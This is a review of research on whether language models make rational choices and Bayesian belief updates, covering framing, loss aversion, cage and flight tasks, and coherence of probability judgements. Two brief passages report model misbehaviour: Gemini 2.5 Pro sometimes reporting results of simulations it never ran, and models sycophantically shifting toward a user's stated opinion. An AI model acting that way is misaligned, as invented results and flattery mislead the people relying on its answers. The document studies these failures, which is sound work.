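The two-urn question, the only one on which all four models agreed completely, gives the weakest evidence of irrationality. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn when betting on red must think that the unknown urn is less than half red. It would then be more than half black, so they should choose it when betting on black. But someone who thinks that red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent both times, and can pick the known urn twice without contradiction. Raising the prize on the unknown urn to $21 would distinguish an aversion to unknown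 odds from a habit of breaking ties cautiously.

Such a habit cannot explain the answers to the 1,000/2,000 problem, where something in the wording changed the models' choices. In all 100 calls, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini took the sure option in one version and the gamble in the other, even though both versions appeared in the same prompt.

### Ten questions about beliefs

The other ten questions either test overconfidence or have answers that follow from logic or probability. One asks whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital does, because small samples vary more. Others test whether a model rates tails as more likely after heads, or rates a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

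Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on eight each, and Llama 3 70B on five. GPT-4's total excludes a question about overconfidence that it answered rationally in 51% of calls, which is not a clear majority. All four models answered the bank teller and coin questions correctly every time.

GPT-4 got a less famous question wrong in all 100 calls. Two urns hold the same proportions of red and green beads, but one holds 10 beads and the other 100. You choose whether to draw 9 times from the small urn or 15 times from the large one, putting the bead back each time, and then guess the majority colour. Fifteen draws give more information than nine, whatever the size of the urn, but GPT-4 always chose the small urn, as people tend to.

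Newer and larger models were less rational on preference questions and more rational on belief questions. The newer large models were 23 percentage points less likely than the older models to answer a preference question rationally, and 41 points more likely to answer a belief question rationally. Compared with small models of the same generation, large models were 33 points less likely to be rational about preferences and 24 points more likely to be rational about beliefs. These estimates come from thousands of answers but only six preference questions, so one or two unusual questions could account for much of the trend.

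### Forecasts and price charts

Bini and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two less familiar tasks, using the six models that could read images. In the forecasting task, a model saw a chart of 40 past values from a random process and predicted the next ones. Each value followed the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is random noise, μ was zero and ρ sets how much of one value carries over to the next. At ρ = 0.2, the best forecast after a value of 50 is 10. Someone who forecasts 30 is treating ρ as if it were 0.6. People typically overestimate ρ in this way, most of all when it is low.

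For forecasts one step ahead, the large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) came close to the true ρ, while the smaller ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated it as people do. Bini and colleagues class GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4. But the large models also overestimated ρ when forecasting five steps ahead, and even one step ahead when the prompt gave them the formula. Knowing the formula made no difference to people in the original experiment.

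In the investment task, each model saw price charts for 1,000 American stocks and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to put into each. In the original experiment, people invested more when the days that stood out on the chart had high returns. Bini and colleagues report that returns on these days influenced large models more than small ones, and therefore call the large models more human-like.

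The regression behind that claim supports a weaker conclusion. For each model family, it gives one coefficient for the effect of salience on the small model and another for how much that effect differed in the large model. The effect for the large model is the sum of the two, which is about −0.002 for GPT-4, −0.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and +0.017 for Claude 3 Opus. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly invested more in stocks with salient gains. In the other two families, the large model mainly avoided such stocks less than the small one did.

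### Instructions and possible causes

Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share by 3.9 points on preference questions and made no clear difference on belief questions. These changes are small, given that the models gave no rational answers to some questions before they received these instructions.

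More detailed instructions did not make the answers more rational. On the three questions based on prospect theory, Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which had no significant effect. They then replaced the procedure with a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. Compared with the rational-investor instruction alone, rational answers fell by 29 points and human-like ones rose by 20.

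Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the trends for preferences and beliefs differ, but they tested neither. First, developers train advanced models on human feedback, rewarding answers that people rate highly, which may make the models' preferences more human. Second, more training data and computing power may help large models identify statistical facts. The low λ of most models in 2026 counts somewhat against the first conjecture, since developers had also trained those models towards answers that people prefer.

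This pattern could also come from what people have written about the questions. Explanations of the bank-teller problem usually give the correct answer, while accounts of the 1,000/2,000 problem mostly describe what people choose, because neither option is correct by itself. A model that learned from both kinds of text would look rational about beliefs and human about preferences, and a larger model might learn more from them. This explanation is also incomplete, because it does not explain why none of the large models gave the usual human answers about small chances, or why the large models forecast better from charts they could not have seen before.

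The answer format may also have contributed. Bini and colleagues' template put the choice before the explanation, so none of these models could work through the problem in writing before choosing. In the June 2026 experiment, at least some of the models reasoned before answering, and the gambles used many different numbers and had no well-known answer. The two studies therefore differ in the age of the models, the answer format and the familiarity of the questions, and neither can show which of these matters most.

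### Famous questions and published tests

Since the first such tests of language models, researchers have worried that the models may already know the questions. In 2023 the psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on classic problems from cognitive psychology. It often did as well as people or better, but small changes to the wording could cause serious errors. A correct answer to the original problem was therefore weak evidence that the model could solve other problems of that type.

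The same year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tested language models on questions that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. As language models grew, they made more of these intuitive errors, until the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them. Since the errors rose and then fell, a trend across a few generations of models may not continue, including the one that Bini and colleagues found for preferences.

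Later benchmarks are broader but still depend on published tests. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines questionnaires, reasoning problems and economic games from six fields, and includes tests of loss aversion and framing. The models ranged from Llama 2 and Vicuna, an early open chat model, to GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models were highly rational overall, that larger models did better, and that models did better in concrete situations than in abstract ones.

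An overall score of this kind combines very different measures. Part of it comes from questionnaires such as the Need for Cognition scale, which asks people how much they enjoy thinking. A model can score well on that scale by answering as someone who enjoys thinking would, regardless of how it would choose between two gambles. The benchmark also includes questionnaires about willingness to take risks, although expected utility theory permits many attitudes to risk. Models can therefore be rated rational overall and still give human-like answers to particular preference questions.

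### When a prompt reports what people chose

It is hard to find out whether a model recognises a question, because developers rarely publish their training data. Yechiam and Tarabeih studied the related question of how a model's choices change when the prompt reports human behaviour. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, with 100 runs per condition.

In one experiment, the prompt described an invented study in which people had faced the ladder of coin-toss bets. In half of the runs, the study's result was that people were loss-averse. In the other half, it was that most people accepted even the bet with equal gains and losses, which the researchers call gain seeking. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 43 or 10,583.

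| Report in the prompt | GPT-4o, large / small study | Qwen, large / small study |
|---|---|---|
| People were loss-averse | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.74 / 1.74 |
| People were gain-seeking | 1.07 / 1.07 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

The reported behaviour changed λ for both models. The number of participants made no significant difference, though a careful reader would trust the larger study more. Neither model became gain-seeking to match the second report. Qwen's λ of 0.93 is what the method gives for someone who follows expected value and accepts ties.

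Another experiment replaced the invented study with the abstracts of the three real analyses of human loss aversion. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract that reported 1.96, and 1.04 after the one that reported 1.07. The effect on Qwen was much smaller, with λ values of 1.17 and 1.05 after the same two abstracts. When GPT-4o received the full first paper, its λ was 1.52. Yechiam and Tarabeih argue that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies, because the models copied a tendency that the text described as a bias.

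That conclusion goes beyond this experiment, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract. Models that made the same choices as the abstract's participants may just have been following that instruction. The invented study is better evidence, and so is Bini and colleagues' experiment, in which a summary of prospect theory made answers more human-like despite a warning against the errors. All of this evidence concerns text in the prompt. It makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that similar text in the training data has a similar effect.

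Two further experiments suggest that the models copied choices without working out what they implied. The prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The choice followed the reported preference in 37.5% of runs when the sure amount was 10, and still did in 17% when it was 5, half the value of the lottery.

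In the second version, people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice doesn't show a liking for Tenits, because 12 is more than 11. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its written answers, GPT-4o inferred a preference for the chosen currency in every run.

In a follow-up with the coin-toss bets, GPT-4o answered for all the bets together instead of one at a time. People's reported behaviour then affected its choices only for bets with equal gains and losses, where copying people did not lower the expected value.

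### New scenarios with equal expected values

If models were only recalling answers to famous problems, the effect should disappear on new ones. For *An Analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote original stories and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the reasoning model o3, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking. Each story offered three options with the same expected value: a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. One version described the points as gains and the other as losses prevented. The table shows how often the five models combined chose the sure option, with about 125 decisions per cell.

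| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade-route dispute | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

In the championship and the two military confrontations, the models took more risk when facing losses, as prospect theory predicts. They showed little difference in the merger and the trade dispute, and in the career story they took less risk when facing losses. No single λ or value function could produce all of these results, because the numbers were the same in every story.

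The largest effect is not clearly an error. In the championship problem, the score is level in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so a coach who cares about winning has good reason to take risks. This argument appeared in GPT-4o's explanation, which described the cautious option as unlikely to change the result. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, by contrast, both versions lead to the same final amounts. Payne also had no matched human sample, so people given these stories might have switched just as often.

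Payne then replaced the stories with mathematical notation for GPT-4o and o3. Both models calculated that the three options were equal and reported indifference every time, whether the numbers stood for gains or losses. The framing effect did not return when Payne made them choose one option. This suggests that the stories caused the differences, although the notation also removed reasons for choosing, such as the need to win a match. In o3's published working, value is proportional to points, which rules out both risk aversion and risk seeking.

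The reasoning models were not consistently less affected by the stories than the other models. According to Payne, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its decisions in the military scenarios, but the options always had equal expected values. In one of these scenarios, framed as a loss, o3 noted the tie and chose a military response because giving way might invite further incursions. In another case, it made the same calculation and chose to negotiate because that carried the least risk.

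## Updating beliefs on evidence

Most of the gambles so far had fixed odds. In many decisions the odds change as evidence arrives, and Bayes' rule specifies how much a belief should change. The textbook belief questions mostly test whether a chooser updates in the right direction, while the experiments below also measure the size of the update.

### Two cages

Two bingo cages hold red and blue balls. Two thirds of the balls in cage A are red, and half of those in cage B are. Someone rolls a die out of your sight and uses cage A if it shows 1 or 2, and cage B otherwise. They draw six balls from that cage, putting each back before drawing the next, and you see four red and two blue. Which cage did they use?

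The sample looks exactly like cage A, since two thirds of it is red. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this sample is under each cage, also favours A:

(2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² / (1/2)⁶ = 1024/729 ≈ 1.40

But the die made A only half as likely as B to begin with. The posterior odds are therefore 0.5 × 1.40 ≈ 0.70, so A has a probability of about 0.41 and B is the better choice. Either a fifth red ball in place of a blue one or a prior of one half instead of one third would double the odds and raise the probability of A to 0.58.

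Someone who picks A after four red balls because the sample resembles it commits base-rate neglect. Conservatism is the opposite error, giving the prior too much weight and the evidence too little. A conservative chooser might still pick B after five red balls. Both errors fit into one formula:

log posterior odds = β₀ + β₁ × log likelihood ratio + β₂ × log prior odds

Bayes' rule sets β₀ to 0 and both weights, β₁ and β₂, to 1. In base-rate neglect, β₁ is larger than β₂, while in conservatism β₂ is the larger. A small imbalance between the weights often doesn't change the choice. After four red balls, for example, a chooser with β₀ = 0 wrongly picks A only if β₁ is more than about twice β₂. Someone with both weights at 0.5 makes the choices that Bayes' rule implies, even though their beliefs are too close to 50%.

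Experiments have found both errors in people. *CogBias* (2026) traces the work on base-rate neglect to experiments Kahneman and Tversky published in 1973. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reported conservatism in people learning how accurate an AI system was. They revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

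### How well people choose

Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed four older experiments of this kind in *Who is More Bayesian*, then gave the same tasks to language models. Students in California and Wisconsin chose between the cages. Participants in a laboratory at the University of Virginia and in an online experiment reported the probability of one cage, and were paid by a rule that made honest reports the most profitable. No participants learned during the experiment whether their answers were right.

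The obvious score is accuracy, the share of choices that agree with Bayes' rule. It treats all mistakes alike, though some reduce the chance of being right far more than others. With a prior of one third, picking A instead of the other cage lowers that chance from 59% to 41% after four red balls, and from 96% to 4% after six blue balls. Mu and colleagues therefore use efficiency, which is the chooser's probability of naming the right cage divided by that of someone who follows Bayes' rule. Two people with equal accuracy can differ in efficiency if one of them makes mistakes on the easy cases.

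People did well by this measure. Efficiency was 96.5% in Wisconsin and 96% in the Virginia laboratory, but 93% in California and 91% online. Paying the Californian students for correct answers made no significant difference.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because even poor strategies score highly. In the Wisconsin trials, which used the cages described above, the prior for cage A was 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%. If those priors were equally common, tossing a coin would score about 71%, always naming the cage with the higher prior about 92%, and judging by the balls alone about 95%. An efficiency of 96.5% is therefore compatible with a good deal of base-rate neglect.

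The fitted weights suggest that no single bias describes everyone in these experiments. Mu and colleagues divided the Wisconsin students into three types. About 32% gave prior and evidence nearly equal weight, 24% were conservative and 44% gave the evidence too much weight. In the Virginia laboratory, they classed 45% as Bayesian with random errors and the rest as conservative. These shares are rough, because choices reveal beliefs only indirectly and another statistical method sorted the Californian students differently.

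### From GPT-3.5 to o1

Mu and colleagues ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since replaced, on the Wisconsin and Virginia tasks. They varied the temperature to imitate differences between people and let the models write out their reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, choosing a cage (Wisconsin) | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy, choosing a cage | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
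| Efficiency, reporting a probability (Virginia) | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Accuracy, reporting a probability | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |

The researchers scored the second task by assuming that a person or model would pick the cage they had said was more probable. GPT-3.5's efficiency was 12.1% below people's in the first task and 21.9% below in the second. GPT-4 was about level with people in the first and 3% below them in the second. GPT-4o was 1% above people in the first and 3.5% above them in the second. In a limited test, the reasoning model o1 had an efficiency close to 100%.

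The result depends on which people the models are compared with. GPT-4 scored 93% in the probability task, lower than the participants in the Virginia laboratory but higher than the online participants, who scored 91%. GPT-4o did better than the average Wisconsin student, but its average was below the 99.5% reached by the most Bayesian type of student.

The models differed more in the probabilities they reported than in their implied choices. The correct posterior explained less than 1% of the variation in GPT-3.5's reports, 42% in GPT-4's, 64% in people's and 88% in GPT-4o's.

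### Errors in the written answers

A person's wrong choice doesn't show which step of their reasoning failed. The models had written out their steps, so Mu and colleagues could look for specific errors in the first task. They had another model, o3-mini, check 500 answers from each model, and they reviewed 50 per model by hand.

| Share of answers that | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
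| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Miscalculated the likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Gave a wrong posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Contradicted their own reasoning in the final choice | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Chose the wrong cage by Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

GPT-3.5 mostly compared the sample with the two cages and ignored the die. That can't fully explain its low efficiency, because a chooser with no other fault would have scored about 95%. Neither base-rate neglect nor conservatism explains why the model also often picked B after four red balls when the prior for A was 60% or 70%, since the sample and the prior both pointed to A.

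GPT-4 nearly always used both the prior and the evidence, but then got the arithmetic wrong. It still chose the right cage in most cases, because a wrong posterior leads to the right choice if it is on the correct side of one half. GPT-4o usually got the arithmetic right as well, but sometimes made a mistake at the last step. In one answer it correctly gave the posterior for A as 2612736/4200459, about 0.62, and then chose B.

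Replacing the cages and balls with ponds and fish made no significant difference to any of the three models. Other kinds of question may be harder. *CogBias* cites a 2024 study that found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people. In the cage problem, GPT-4 ignored the prior in only 1.4% of its answers. Some of the difference may be because the cage problem states the prior as a roll of a die and the cage prompts left room to calculate.

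### Inferring what a traveller wants

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that supplies almost none of the numbers Bayes' rule needs, whereas the prompt in the cage problem supplies them all. The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which the traveller wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

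The traveller's preferences are fixed. For each of these four features, they strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference. This gives 624 possible travellers, excluding the one with no preferences at all. Suppose the traveller picks a direct flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750 over slower, cheaper flights with stops. They may dislike long journeys, stops, or both, or they may like high prices, as some travellers in the simulation do. A good assistant has to keep all these explanations open until later choices rule some out.

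The researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that does this exactly. It starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely. It then updates their probabilities by checking which of them would have made the observed choice, and uses the updated probabilities to recommend a flight. After each round, the researchers tested the program, eight language models and a group of people on 100 new sets of flights. The people saw only 48 of the 624 simulated travellers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

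| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

In this study, people improved more between the first and last rounds than seven of the eight models, but three models still ended up more accurate than people. People and models all scored far below the Bayesian Assistant. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) cites the study as evidence that models' updates deviate from Bayes' rule more than people's do, but the results are more mixed.

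Neither asking the models to reason step by step, nor giving them the flights as bare numbers, nor extending the task to 30 rounds meaningfully improved their performance. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

That assumption is more accurate for real people. When Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people to choose flights for themselves, the untrained models predicted their choices well from the start, because many people prefer cheap flights. But the predictions did not improve as the models saw more of a person's choices.

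### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

The researchers then trained two versions of each of the three smaller models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One version was trained on examples of an assistant that always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. The other was trained on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its many wrong guesses in early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the last round for the original model, the version trained on correct answers and the version trained on Bayesian guesses, in that order.

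| Model | Flights | Hotels | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 61%, 76% | 37%, 53%, 66% | 54%, 61%, 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38%, 62%, 75% | 41%, 56%, 65% | 59%, 63%, 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 53%, 68% | 36%, 48%, 59% | 43%, 66%, 69% |

Training on the Bayesian guesses worked better than training on the correct answers in every case, although many of the guesses were wrong. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the assistant cannot yet know. Training on it rewards the model for an answer the evidence doesn't support, whereas the Bayesian guess always follows from the evidence.

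The models were trained only on flights, so their gains on hotels and shopping suggest they learned something more general. The shopping task used real product descriptions, for which an exact Bayesian program would be hard to write. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself with the real travellers, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

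Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues reanalysed these models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), focusing on Gemma. They measured how often it recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant. The rate was 84% after training on Bayesian guesses, 69% after training on correct answers and close to chance without training. When the model trained on Bayesian guesses got a recommendation wrong, it favoured the Bayesian Assistant's second choice much more than its third. Changing the order of the earlier rounds had no significant effect on either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires.

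The researchers also trained linear formulas, called probes, to predict the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the traveller from each model's internal activity. The probes worked best on the model trained on Bayesian guesses and less well on the one trained on correct answers. The researchers found no sign of those beliefs in the untrained model.

A separate program that made recommendations from the decoded beliefs was no more Bayesian than the model trained on Bayesian guesses, so that model's remaining mistakes come mainly from imperfect beliefs. The model trained on correct answers held more information about the traveller than it used. Transplanting the beliefs of the model trained on Bayesian guesses into it improved its recommendations, but not to that model's level. The researchers found evidence that a model acts on the decoded beliefs only for the one trained on Bayesian guesses.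 This evidence is partial, because altering the beliefs changed the model's recommendations only to a limited extent.

### Stated likelihoods, reasoning and code

Newer models can do much better when they have the numbers and space to work through the problem. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026), Filbry, Melo and Gal built an artificial science task called ProteinWorld. The model chooses among six experiments to identify which of eight invented proteins it is studying. The prompt states the prior and the exact probability of each result for each protein. The proteins and their properties are newly invented for each world, so the model cannot have read the answer.

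The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities q were from the correct ones p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up the following over all the hypotheses θ:

p(θ) × log[p(θ) / q(θ)]

The total is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. It becomes large when a model gives a probability near zero to a hypothesis that the evidence still supports.

Without reasoning, all five open models tested, from Qwen 2.5 to Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, soon gave probabilities far from the correct posterior. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program that ran its own experiments. The newer models often identified the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

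When the three models that could reason before answering did so, their divergence in the simpler version of ProteinWorld fell almost to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program's performance throughout. As with Tak and colleagues' Qwen3 models, the gain must come from the written reasoning. The few remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no simple formula gives the likelihoods, so the solver has to estimate them by simulating many random cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation but had no way to run one, and it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. When the researchers let it write and run Python code, it built a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

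The gains were smaller in Twenty Questions, in which the model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model isn't told how likely a "yes" is for each animal, so the researchers applied Bayes' rule to its own estimates of those likelihoods and compared the results with its beliefs. Reasoning helped all three models, but even Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent with Bayes' rule only for the first ten questions.

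These results suggest why the cage and flight experiments conflict. When a prompt states the prior and the likelihoods, a model can calculate the update by writing out its working or running code. In the flight task, the model has to come up with the hypotheses, judge how well each one explains every choice, and keep track of the results, all without being asked to. Turning the flights into bare numbers didn't help because the likelihoods were still missing.

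One of Qiu and colleagues' side experiments supports this explanation. They asked the models to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a separate program work out the best flight from those ratings. This generally gave better recommendations than asking the models for a flight directly, so the models were not using all the information they had when they chose flights. The explanation may not hold for current reasoning models, though, because the flight experiment included none and they might work out the missing likelihoods themselves.

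### Beliefs that nobody states

Even when no correct posterior exists, researchers can test whether a model's updates follow from its own prior and likelihoods. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this using the probabilities that models assign to text, rather than asking models to state numbers. For example, they measured how much more likely a model was to complete "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen than with William Shakespeare, before and after the speaker mentioned a liking for social observers. They then compared the change with the model's likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the model found the same remark after the speaker named Austen than after the speaker named Shakespeare.

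They call the correlation between the two the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It rose with model size, for instance from 0.66 for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for the one with 8 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.91.

Every model updated too little. The slope of actual against expected changes in log odds was 0.38 for the smaller Llama model and 0.46 for the larger. The highest slope was 0.48, for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. At that slope, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only about 3. Larger models usually under-updated less, but not in every family.

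The slope was lower when the evidence was an improbable piece of text, and random error in the likelihoods can also flatten it. The result therefore shouldn't be equated with human conservatism, even though people in the experiment on AI accuracy also updated about half as far as they should. The models were small and had no training as chat models, so the result describes raw text predictors more than the assistants people use.

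Checking whether a model's posteriors agree with its own priors and likelihoods can be too easy a test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 study in which people made judgements about someone based on their gender. GPT-4o and Claude, like the people in the original study, gave posteriors that broadly agreed with their own priors and likelihoods. In one part of the replication, however, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite. Evidence that extreme makes the posterior nearly certain whatever the prior, so a model that neglects base rates would also pass the test. Claude also gave the lowest possible fairness rating every time to a person who made the same kind of Bayesian judgement.

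Language models also make updating errors in longer exchanges. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested large models in persuasion games about whether to convict a defendant. The models' beliefs correlated moderately with the Bayesian posterior, but they gave too little weight to weak evidence that arrived late and contradicted stronger earlier evidence. They still departed from Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to follow it.

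In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tracked models' beliefs over many rounds of a game. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played against one of two types of opponent and had to work out which type from its moves. The researchers used probes to read the models' beliefs from their internal activity, and also asked the models to state them. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. By round 10, the internal beliefs' coherence coefficient had fallen to less than half its starting value. Llama's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small.

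The prompt listed every earlier move, so the models had the information they needed. But the opponent's first and most recent moves were much easier to read from Llama's internal activity than those in between. The prompt also said that players might adapt, although the opponent's strategy was fixed. The possibility of adaptation would be a reason to give old moves less weight, but not to underreact to new ones.

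As in the flight task, the models did not make full use of the information they had, so better beliefs alone would not have been enough. If they had made the best move according to their internal beliefs, they would have earned more in about 95% of games. The prompt asked for a single letter and nothing else, so they could not work out the best move in writing.

### A user's opinion as evidence

In ordinary conversations, much of the new information a model gets is the user's opinion. If the model moves towards that opinion, the shift may be flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, or it may be a reasonable response to evidence, since people often have reasons for their opinions. Atwell and colleagues tried to distinguish the two.

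Suppose a model gives an outcome a 70% probability, then raises it to 95% when the user predicts that outcome. This multiplies the odds by about 8, from about 2.3 to 19. The update would be rational if the user were about 8 times as likely to predict the outcome when it will happen as when it won't. Few people are that well informed about uncertain matters, but some are, so the shift alone doesn't prove flattery.

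The researchers therefore asked models for each probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion attributed to an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the third party's opinion moves a model from 70% to 80% and the user's moves it to 95%, they count the extra 15 points as sycophancy. The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. Several models showed this extra shift.

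The third party is a sensible but imperfect control. Users may know more than a stranger about their own conversation or culture, which would justify a somewhat larger shift. The experiment shows that models treat the two sources differently, but it shows less clearly how much of the difference is irrational.

Atwell and colleagues also asked the models for their priors and likelihoods, and used Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior that each model should have reached. Sycophancy usually increased the error in models that already updated too much. In models that updated too little, it could reduce the error, because pressure from the user happened to offset the shortfall. A model can therefore get closer to the Bayesian answer through sycophancy rather than better reasoning. Training models to give the posterior implied by their own earlier answers significantly reduced both the sycophancy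 and the error.

The wording of a topic can also affect models more than people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), models simulated real people whose opinions were measured before and after they received new information. Each simulation started from the person's first opinion. Wording the topic for or against a proposal had no significant effect on how far the real people changed their minds, but it did affect the simulated changes on at least one topic for Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. In one comparison, Claude's simulated opinions moved by −0.50 under one wording and −0.13 under the other, while people's moved by −0.43 and −0.36.

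## Probability judgements and the rules of probability

The rules of probability cover how beliefs held at the same time should fit together, as well as how beliefs should change with new evidence, which is the role of Bayes' rule. Researchers can test whether beliefs fit together without knowing the truth, by asking for several related probabilities and checking whether the answers are consistent.

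### Four judgements and a sure loss

Suppose a forecaster says that a random day in England has a 50% chance of being rainy, a 40% chance of being cold, a 30% chance of being both and a 50% chance of being at least one of the two. Each number looks reasonable by itself. But adding the chances of rain and cold counts the days with both twice, so the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

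The forecaster's numbers give 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1.

A forecaster who bets at these odds will lose money whatever the weather. Suppose each ticket pays $1 if its event happens, and the forecaster treats the stated probability as a fair price. The forecaster buys a "rain" ticket for 50 cents and a "cold" ticket for 40 cents, then sells a "both" ticket for 30 cents and an "either" ticket for 50 cents. The forecaster has paid 90 cents and received 80, and loses the 10-cent difference because the payouts on the tickets bought and sold are equal in any weather.

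| Weather | Forecaster collects | Forecaster pays out | Result after ticket prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and cold | $2 | $2 | −$0.10 |
| Only rainy, or only cold | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

Incoherence also reduces accuracy. If the forecaster changes the four numbers to 47.5%, 37.5%, 32.5% and 52.5%, they become coherent, and the sum of their squared errors falls by 0.0025 whatever the weather turns out to be.

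A second test uses the law of total probability. If Z is something that may or may not be true, then

P(X) = P(Z)·P(X|Z) + P(not Z)·P(X|not Z)

A direct estimate of X should therefore match the estimate built up from its parts.

Passing one test is only weak evidence that someone's probability judgements follow the rules. Someone who answers 50% to every question satisfies the first equation but fails P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0, because the left side comes to 0.5.

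### Human-like deviations in 2024

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied eight such equations to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all long since replaced. The models estimated probabilities for 24 pairs of events, 12 about English weather and 12 about politics and society, and the prompt allowed only a number as a reply. The human data used for comparison came from an experiment published in 2020.

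How far people's judgements deviate from the rules of probability depends on how many terms in an equation are added and how many are subtracted. When there are equal numbers of each, the average result is close to zero, as it should be. With one more added term than subtracted, the average is too high, and with two more it is about twice as far off. All four models showed this pattern. The larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

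When the models answered the same question several times, their answers, like people's, varied most when the average was near 50% and least when it was near 0 or 100%.

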